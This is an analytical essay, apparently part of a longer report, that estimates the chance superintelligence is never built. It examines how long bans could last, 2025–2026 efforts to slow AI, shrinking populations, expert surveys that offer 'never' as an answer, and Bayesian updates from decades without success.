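If a worldwide ban on superintelligence had a 1% chance of lapsing each year, its chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.99^*n*. That chance falls to 50% after 69 years, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000, so the ban would be certain to lapse eventually.

The ban could last forever if it became harder to break over time. Suppose the yearly chance of a lapse starts at 1% and halves every 50 years. The total hazard over all future time is then 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72. By the same rule as for the arrival of superintelligence, the chance that the ban never lapses is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. The table shows how much this result depends on the starting chance and the halving time.

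| Yearly chance of a lapse at the start | Halves every 10 years | Halves every 50 years | Halves every 100 years | Halves every 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 49% | 3% | 0.1% | practically 0% |

The improvement also has to continue without end. If the chance of a lapse fell to 0.01% a year and stayed there, the ban would have even odds of lapsing within the next 6,900 years or so. The chance must also fall fast enough. If the annual chance after *t* years were 1/(100 + *t*), it would be down to 0.1% after 900 years, but the ban would still be certain to lapse eventually.

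Bostrom lists what a permanent decision to give up a technology would require. People would have to become so unwilling to develop it that they halted innovation that looks very hard to stop. The decision would have to apply everywhere, so that no country or underground movement could continue the work. It would also have to survive attempts to overturn it for tens of thousands of years and beyond.

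A ban could grow stronger in some ways as it aged. Inspectors would gain experience and build records of who owned which chips. If the ban also closed the most advanced chip factories, the skills needed to run them would disappear as their engineers retired. People who had grown up under the ban might take it for granted, as people do with many old laws.

AI itself could be the strongest support for a ban. A government could use systems well below superintelligence to watch every data centre and read every research paper. It could also copy these systems exactly, so the ban would not depend on each new generation of officials agreeing with it. Bostrom thinks a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance and population control might preserve the status quo for a very long time.

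He adds that such powers could change human life so much that the result would no longer count as a status quo. That is an objection to the scenario he was discussing, in which the human condition stays much the same. It matters less here, because a society could change beyond recognition and still have no superintelligence. But a government that relied on ever better AI to enforce the ban might end up building superintelligence itself.

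Other changes would weaken a ban. The most important is probably cheaper computation, which also makes the completion conjecture plausible. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate for chips and algorithms, the cost of a given computation falls about fourfold a year. Inspectors who at first had to watch a few giant companies would soon have to watch universities and small firms as well. A ban that got harder to break over time would probably have to limit progress in chips and software generally, which would make it much more expensive and give more people a reason to oppose it.

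Competition would also make a ban harder to maintain. Fisher and Severini trace this argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines, because they had so much to gain. Fisher and Severini add that believing this increases the pressure. Someone who is sure that a rival will build superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first, but holding back is less risky if they expect the rival to hold back too. A ban is therefore more likely to lapse if people expect it to.

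If a ban lapsed, governments could notice and renew it before anyone built a superintelligence, perhaps many times. But someone would have a chance to build one during each gap, and a single success would mean that development had not stopped for good.

A ban could also lead to "never" without lasting for ever, if it held until the civilisation that imposed it ended. If a ban has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, and the yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe is 0.1%, the catastrophe comes first in about 9% of cases. For a very strong ban, with a 0.01% yearly chance of lapsing, it comes first in about 91%. These figures assume that the ban doesn't change the other risks. A government strong enough to enforce it might also be better at preventing engineered pandemics, or it might itself be dangerous.

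### Attempts to stop or slow AI in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet imposed a ban of this kind, and the best-known campaigns do not ask for a permanent one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has collected more than 71,000 signatures. According to the institute's announcement, the signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

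A ban with such conditions could still become permanent if nobody ever met them. Scientists might never agree that people can control a system far more intelligent than themselves, or the public might never want one. To estimate how long the ban would last, a forecaster would have to add the yearly chance that people meet the conditions to the yearly chance that someone breaks the ban or governments abandon it. The ban could be permanent only if both chances shrank fast enough over time.

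On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). They object in particular to the companies treating their own development of unsafe products as inevitable.

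Even if the groups won everything they asked for, the order would bind only five American companies. Other developers, including those in China, could continue, and a higher court could overturn the order. The order would cause a significant delay, but it would meet neither of Bostrom's requirements that a ban be global and permanent.

Governments have mostly discussed coordination and pace. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for countries to rein in the race to superintelligence. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Countries could coordinate and pace their work and still eventually build a superintelligence.

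Many people inside the industry also want the ability to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that these tools do not exist yet, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Without such tools, the world also lacks the means to stop AI research for good.

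Anthropic has slowed down slightly on its own. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November, he proposed legislation in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei considered this substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

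Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research. If developers instead waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, and kept doing so as progress accelerated, the full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. Amodei's suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

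Such delays have almost no effect on the probability that superintelligence never arrives. With *e* at 0.1% a year, each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points, because a permanent catastrophe has another year in which to happen first. A three-day delay adds less than a thousandth of a point. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios reported, would add only a little over one point in this way.

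A long international slowdown could matter more because of the institutions it left behind. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, since it thinks making the risk very small will take many years and the American lead is much too short for that. Such an agreement would need inspectors, limits on chips and penalties, and a later government could use them to enforce a permanent ban. Lifland and his colleagues, however, want to hold dangerous AI back only until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If negotiations fail, they would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

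### Running out of researchers

Research could also fade away without a disaster or a ban. In *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examined what would happen to new ideas if the world's population kept shrinking. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay constant. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put the fertility rate at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

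In his simplest model, people produce ideas in proportion to their numbers. If *A* is the stock of knowledge and *N* the population, then

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = α*N*, with *N* = *N*_0 × e^(−η*t*),

where α is a constant and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. The growth rate of knowledge therefore shrinks at the rate η as well. If it starts at *g*, all the future growth adds up to *g*/η, and knowledge levels off at

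*A** = *A*_0 × exp(*g*/η).

If knowledge now grows by 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, knowledge never exceeds about 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. When he also allows for ideas getting harder to find, using estimates from several industries, the limit falls to 1.6–1.9 times its present level.

In Jones's model, a constant population keeps having new ideas however small it is. Its knowledge grows more and more slowly but without limit, unlike that of a shrinking population.

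Shrinking effort limits total AI research in the same way as in the earlier example of a 5% yearly decline. If effort falls 1% a year, all future effort adds up to 1/0.01 = 100 years of work at today's rate. If AI research so far equals ten years at that rate, total effort can never exceed 11 times the effort so far. If superintelligence has a 90% chance of being solvable at all, and the hardest plausible case needs 10^10 times the effort so far, the probability of never is then about 91%.

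But the number of AI researchers doesn't have to fall with the population. Only a small share of people work on AI, and that share could grow. If it rose 100-fold, it could offset a population decline of 1% a year for about 460 years. Including the work done as the number of researchers then declined, the total would be 560 years of work at today's rate instead of 100.

The population may not shrink for ever either, because even a small group that keeps growing could eventually reverse the decline. Jones notes that evolution might eventually favour groups with more children. He gives Israel's ultra-Orthodox community as a possible example, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If 1% of the world's people belonged to groups that grew by 1% a year, while everyone else declined by 1% a year, the total population would fall for about 230 years, to a fifth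 of its present size, and then start to grow again. This assumes that the children in these groups keep their parents' habits, and many may not.

The most direct reply to the argument is that AI systems now do research themselves. Jones's model links ideas to the number of people, but according to a summary of another of his papers, quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers".

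The two trends also move at very different speeds. A population that shrinks by 1% a year loses about a tenth of its people in a decade. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of growth at recent rates would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of an AI system for every one running today than there are people on Earth. Even if that growth stopped early, the total research done over time would have no upper limit as long as machines kept supplying a fixed amount each year, because a constant supply of AI researchers has the same effect in Jones's model as a constant population.

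This reply is weaker if some necessary part of research always needs people. If people had to do a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times faster, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example, so 100 years of human effort would produce at most 1,000 years of progress at today's rate. People or robots would also have to keep the power stations and chip factories running as the population fell. For a shrinking population to prevent superintelligence, AI would therefore have to stall before it could take over these tasks, and the population would have to keep falling for centuries without anyone overcoming the stall.

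## What experts have said about "never"

Researchers have polled experts about the future of AI since the early 1970s, but have rarely offered "never" as an answer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. They estimated how many years it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence, and the last category was more than 50 years. That category would have included both someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who thought it impossible.

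### A vote in 2006

In 2006, Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop there that gave the field its name. The audience included the surviving participants of that workshop, many prominent AI researchers and a group of graduate students. They answered multiple-choice questions, three of which offered "never" as an option.

| When will this first happen? | Votes | "Never" |
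|---|---|---|
| Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 41% |
| We understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 21% |
| We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 14% |

On the first question, another 41% chose "more than 50 years", and only 18% or so expected machines to get there within 50 years.

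Attendees were much more willing to say "never" about "every other aspect of human intelligence" than about simulating human thought. Some of them may have counted emotions or consciousness as aspects of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only superior cognitive performance, so probably fewer than the 41% who said "never" would have ruled out superintelligence.

The 41% is also a share of votes, not a probability. Suppose everyone chose the answer they thought most likely. With five answers available, someone could vote "never" while giving it only slightly more than 20%, and someone who voted for a date could still give "never" almost 50%. The average probability that voters gave "never" could then have been anywhere from about 8% to 70%.

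### The "never" boxes of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom's own survey comes closer to measuring a probability. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They counted 170 responses, but some people were counted twice because they belonged to more than one group.

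The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. For each chance, they could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Two of the 170 respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for the 50% chance, and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% chance.

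Someone who ticked "never" for the 90% chance of human-level AI may still have expected it to arrive. The tick means that they thought the chance of arrival would never reach 90%, so they gave "never" a probability above 10%. Similarly, a tick for the 50% chance implies a probability of "never" above 50%, and a tick for the 10% chance implies a probability above 90%.

These answers put limits on the group's average probability of "never". The limits are this report's own calculation, based on the assumptions that all 170 answered the question and that anyone who ticked "never" at one probability level also ticked it at the higher ones.

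| Boxes ticked "never" | Respondents | Probability each gives to never |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 90% to 100% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| none | 142 | 0% to 10% |

If everyone was at the bottom of their range, the average is

(2 × 90% + 5 × 50% + 21 × 10% + 142 × 0%)/170 ≈ 4%.

If everyone was at the top, it is

(2 × 100% + 5 × 90% + 21 × 50% + 142 × 10%)/170 ≈ 18%.

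Almost half of that upper limit comes from the 142 people who ticked nothing. Ticking nothing could mean anything from thinking arrival certain to giving "never" a 9% chance. If those 142 people each gave "never" 1% at most, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

Müller and Bostrom reported the number of "never" ticks but left them out of their averages. The omission hardly affects the median year for a 50% chance, which was 2040, but it matters more for the 90% chance, where the median was 2075. If the 28 ticks had counted as later than every date, that median would have been around the 60th percentile of the years the other 142 people gave. The mean year for a 90% chance was 2183, and counting each tick as the year 5000, the last one available, would have raised it to about 2650.

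The limits of 4% and 18% also leave out most ways development could stop. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". That rules out a catastrophe that ends research, and many respondents probably thought it ruled out a worldwide ban too. A smaller survey by Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011 also told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The answers are therefore mainly about whether human-level AI is impossible or unreachable.

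Some respondents don't seem to have taken the word "never" literally. A separate question asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is about 30 people, but only seven ticked "never" when asked by what year human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. At least 23 people therefore said that no method would ever help, yet still named a year. They may have meant that no single method would be enough.

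People who reject the whole idea may also have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom checked for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied to answer, but only three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

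### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked separately about superintelligence, which they described as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. Respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, then estimate the chance that superintelligence would follow within 2 years and within 30 years.

| Group | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
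|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |

This question had no "never" option, so any probability a respondent did not assign to the first 30 years could mean a later arrival or none at all. The median estimate among the most cited authors was 50%, far below the 75% usually quoted from the survey.

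The mean answer for 30 years was 62%, so on average respondents gave at most 38% to superintelligence never following human-level AI. Adding the earlier 18% puts their average probability that superintelligence never arrives at no more than about 56%. That probability is still at least about 4%, since a superintelligence by this description would also count as human-level AI. Under Bostrom's usual, stricter definition, "never" could be even more likely.

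These answers also predate modern language models, and the same people might answer differently today.

### Why fitted curves always reach 100%

The best-known later surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and included questions about when unaided machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of reaching the milestone was 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods.

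Respondents typed numbers into text boxes, so those who wanted to answer "never" to the first version had to enter a very large number of years, and some apparently did. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers.

| Raw answers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 90% chance: median | 50 | 100 |
| Years until a 90% chance: 85th percentile | 100 | 500 |
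| Years until a 90% chance: mean | 457,000 | about 1 million |
| Mean chance of arrival within 40 years | 55% | not asked |
| Mean chance of arrival within 50 years | not asked | 25% |

If one person in a thousand answers "a billion years", that answer alone raises the mean to a million years. Such an answer is more likely to be a way of writing "never" than a serious forecast.

The second version lets a person give a low chance, but not say what happens afterwards. On average, the answers imply that the probability of never is at most 45% for tasks and 75% for occupations. At least 15% of respondents gave full automation of occupations no chance within 50 years.

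To combine the answers, the AI Impacts researchers fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three numbers and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution always rises to 100%, so in the published results everyone appears to expect full automation eventually, whether or not they do.

To see how much this can change a forecast, suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that machines will never do every task. If they ever do, she expects them to take 25 years on average, with a constant chance per year. She would answer about 20% for 10 years, 33% for 20 years and 48% for 40 years. A gamma distribution with a shape of 0.7 and a scale of 105 years matches all three answers to within about one percentage point. But it gives a 91% chance of arrival within 200 years and more than 99% within 500, whereas her own forecast never goes above 60%. The fitted curve leaves out her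 40% chance of "never", which no one could have inferred from her three answers.

Adamczewski also found that the fitted curves could badly misstate a respondent's answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. When the fit was poor, the curve often matched two of the answers and missed the third badly, and the one it missed was always the 10% or the 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This reduced the probability left for later dates or never from 10% to 0.02%.

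These errors have little effect on the combined forecast, which barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three points. But the flexible curves also reach 100%, so this comparison doesn't test how much the forecast would change if curves could level off below 100%.

The method of combining experts' answers has a larger effect. If eight out of ten experts are certain that full automation will arrive by 2100 and two are certain that it never will, the average chance of arrival stays at 80% permanently. The median chance is 100%, and the two sceptics' answers don't affect it. Using AI Impacts' averaging method, Adamczewski calculated that the chance of machines being able to do every occupation reaches 50% in 2110 but 80% only in 2843. About a fifth of the averaged probability therefore falls more than eight centuries away, even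 though no fitted curve includes "never". Adamczewski's preferred summary, which uses medians and combines the questions about tasks and occupations, reaches 80% in 2103. That summary gives little sign that a sizeable minority of researchers doubted full automation would come even by 2500.

### The effect of wording

The AI Impacts researchers reported a median of 2047 for AI doing every task and 2116 for AI doing every occupation, though the two ought to be nearly the same achievement. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which might explain a little of the gap. Adamczewski also found that people asked how likely the achievement was within a given number of years expected later dates than people asked for the year when it would reach a given probability.

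Wording could affect "never" even more, because many people would give it a small probability, and small probabilities are hard to express consistently. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave one chance in some number after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. If people gave "never" 5% in one format and almost nothing in another, it would be hard to tell which figure they believed.

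### Forecasts with a cut-off date

Newer surveys often ask about arrival before a particular year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a standing panel gave in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, forecasters with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Panelists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

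The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

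The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, exists but costs too much, or arrives without the panel agreeing that it has. The median expert's probability that AGI never arrives is therefore probably well below 20%. The probability that superintelligence never arrives could be higher than 20%, since AI could pass this test and then stop improving.

The year 2050 is also easy to misread because it is a conditional median. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a conditional median of 2050, gives it only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so a person with all of these median answers would have an overall median in the late 2050s.

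The two-part format would give the probability of "never" directly if the first question asked whether AGI will ever exist, instead of whether the panel will recognise it before 2100.

Like other forecasts with a cut-off date, those on forecasting platforms don't distinguish superintelligence arriving late from it never arriving. On Metaculus, where thousands of volunteers make predictions, a question about a date typically covers a fixed range. Forecasters can put some probability beyond the end of the range, but that probability includes both outcomes.

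In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. People sometimes cite this as evidence that experts doubt AGI will arrive, but the question was only about current approaches. Respondents could doubt those and still expect AGI to arrive some other way.

### What the AI Futures Project's model assumes

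Some forecasters build a simulation and then adjust its results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI automates AI research and how far AI then improves. It defines an AI as superintelligent if, on virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

In some runs of the model, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, which delays superintelligence until AI has more computing power but doesn't permanently prevent it. With Lifland's settings, improvements in AI's ability to choose good experiments were enough on their own to make progress accelerate in 38% of runs. The other 62% is not the probability that superintelligence never arrives, because more computing power and better coding also drive progress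 in the model.

The AI Futures Project's model is a poor guide to the probability of "never" because it largely assumes that superintelligence will arrive. It extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project reasons that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so it prefers a curve that rises to infinity. Users can choose a slower curve, but the default excludes the possibility that AI permanently falls short on long tasks. Kokotajlo wrote that a model like this is appropriate only for someone who has already considered whether AGI is possible.

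The forecasters' personal adjustments show how much the later part of a timeline depends on judgement. Lifland moved his median for AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages. He moved his 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. His probability that AGI never arrives is therefore at most 6%, and most of that 6% could be for arrivals later in the century.

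In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the forecast excludes one of the main ways superintelligence might never be built.

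Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR's estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from there to superiority in every field may require data that AI can't gather quickly, and the estimate is no evidence about that step. So it gives someone who expected AI to reach a ceiling below superintelligence no reason to change their mind. This is right if the ceiling comes from a lack of feedback from the outside world, but faster research is some evidence against the idea that AI will stall because there are too few people to do the research.

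### How accurate the forecasters have been

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

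The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the same kind of error. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on METR's measure, and their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

This record is a reason to distrust experts who give "never" a high probability because they think progress is slow. It is a much weaker reason to distrust experts who expect progress to be fast and then stop.

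The results also depend on which experts are asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, roughly typical of junior professionals concerned with AI safety, whose median predictions for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. At AI@50, 41% of voters had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Nearly two decades of progress probably explain part of the difference, but so does the choice of respondents, since people who think human-level AI is impossible seldom choose careers preparing for it.

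## How to weigh "never" against expert timelines

Most published timelines come from people who expect advanced AI to arrive. Someone who trusts such a timeline, but also gives "never" some probability, can combine the two with the formula given earlier, sometimes called the mixture rule:

P(arrival by year *t*) = (1 − *p*) × *C*(*t*).

Here *p* is the probability that superintelligence never arrives, and *C*(*t*) is the probability that it arrives by year *t*, assuming it arrives at some point. If *C*(2045) is 50% and *p* is 10%, the overall chance of superintelligence by 2045 is 0.9 × 50% = 45%.

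| Conditional timeline's value | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% | 7% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 45% | 35% |
| 90% | 89% | 81% | 63% |
| 100% (the far future) | 99% | 90% | 70% |

If a forecast gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by some early date, adding a 10% chance of "never" lowers that only to 9%. In the far future, the same adjustment lowers the chance that it has arrived from nearly 100% to about 90%, and almost all of the remaining 10% is the chance that it never will.

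### Discounting twice

Multiplying a forecast by the chance that superintelligence ever arrives works only if the forecast assumes that it will. Many experts instead give an overall forecast, which already includes the chance of "never". Suppose an expert gives a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2045, after allowing 10% for "never". Multiplying by 0.9 again gives 40.5%, which is equivalent to assuming a 19% chance of "never". Someone who thinks "never" has a 20% chance should first undo the expert's discount and then apply their own (45% / 0.9 × 0.8 = 40%).

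Experts seldom publish their probability of "never", but a survey's wording can show whether their answers already allow for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, so probabilities based on those dates need to be reduced to allow for the chance that it doesn't. Many people in the AI Impacts survey gave their overall chance of arrival within 10, 20 or 40 years, which already includes any doubt that it will ever happen. The curve fitted to their answers leaves out that doubt only in its later part, so reducing the curve's probability at 20 years would count the doubt twice, but some reduction is needed at 500 years.

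The answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey may already include the chance that human-level AI is impossible, but they leave out the chance of a catastrophe, so a reader needs to add only that.

A risk that development permanently stops lowers the chance of arrival in the near term by less than it lowers the chance of arrival at any time, because the stop may come later. With the earlier yearly chances of 2% for arrival and 0.1% for a permanent stop, the probability of never is about 5%. The chance of arrival within 20 years would be 33.0% without the risk of a stop and is 32.7% with it, because a stop probably won't happen that soon. Multiplying 33.0% by 0.95 would give 31.4%, which is too low. The mixture rule still holds, but *C*(*t*) has to describe only the futures in which superintelligence arrives before a stop, and in those it tends to arrive a little earlier than it would without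 the risk.

### What decades of failure show

Researchers have tried to build human-level AI since the 1950s, but they haven't produced anything that everyone agrees is human-level. Davidson worked out how much this should raise the probability that AGI is impossible. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

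In his simplest model, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower that chance. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(300 + *n*). In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the chance starts at 1/100, and a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

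By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. If AGI is possible, the chance of this was

(299/300) × (300/301) × … × (362/363) = 299/363 ≈ 82%,

since everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures were certain. Davidson's central case started with a 10% chance of impossibility, which Bayes' rule raises to

0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.82) ≈ 12%.

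His low case starts at 20% but uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, so the 20% rises only to about 21%. Six more years of failure, to the end of 2026, hardly change the 12%. Even if nobody had built AGI by 3000, the 12% would have risen only to about 33%.

The update is small because the model gave quick success a low probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gives an even chance of AGI within 300 years, so 64 years of failure are not very surprising. People who were more optimistic at the start should update more.

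| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | 10% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 11% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 12% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 15% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 47% | 67% |

Davidson found the updates in the bottom row implausibly large. He took their size as a reason to reject such a high first-trial probability, not to think AGI impossible.

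The result also depends on what counts as a trial. In one of Davidson's versions, each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system is a trial. Computation has grown enormously, so there have been many failed trials, and with optimistic settings they raise the initial 20% to 50%. In another version, trials begin only once AI systems use about as much computation as a brain. Few such trials had taken place by 2020, so the 20% rises only to 22%. Anyone who thinks earlier computers were far too weak to succeed should learn very little from their failure.

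Davidson set the starting 10% partly to allow for the possibility that AGI needs so many separate achievements that a century of work would almost certainly fail. The 10% therefore covers some of what this report calls "unreachable" as well as "impossible". He thought the weight should be fairly small because people are an existence proof that general intelligence is possible. He would have started much higher for turning lead into gold by alchemy. Superintelligence has no such proof, which is a reason to start somewhat above 10%.

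### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same kind of update in everyday searches. In one of their examples, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. Otherwise it is somewhere else. If *L*_0 is the initial chance that it is in the desk and *n* is the number of drawers, the chance after *i* empty drawers is

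*L*_*i* = *L*_0 × (*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *L*_0 × *i*).

| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, someone searching a desk becomes less confident that the item is in the desk at all, but more confident that it is in the next drawer. Similarly, suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence will arrive this century or not at all. If it hasn't arrived by 2090, they could doubt much more that it ever will, yet think it more likely to arrive within the next year than they would have in 2000.

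If a forecaster gives "never" a probability of exactly zero, no amount of waiting could convince them that superintelligence won't arrive. Sherlock Holmes has the same problem in a story that Falk and her co-authors discuss. He is sure that one of six busts of Napoleon contains a pearl, so finding five empty would only convince him that it was in the sixth.

For a timeline, the formula becomes

P(never, given no arrival by *t*) = *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *C*(*t*))].

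In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, an online discussion from 2011, commenters applied the hope function to AI. They assumed a 10% chance, as of 2000, that the relevant kind of AI was impossible, and tried several timelines for when it would arrive if it was possible. The table shows how that 10% would rise if the AI did not arrive.

| No AI by | Any year from 2000 to 2100 equally likely | Normal curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | Constant yearly chance, average wait 50 years |
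|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 14% | 10% | 17% |
| 2050 | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| 2070 | 27% | 83% | 31% |
| 2090 | 53% | over 99% | 40% |

The normal curve makes the most confident prediction about timing, so its dates passing without AGI raises the probability of "never" the most. This matters for people with short timelines today, such as Kokotajlo, who left only a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. If 2050 comes without AGI, he should give "never" a 50% chance if it made up three percentage points of that 6%, or 17% if it made up only one.

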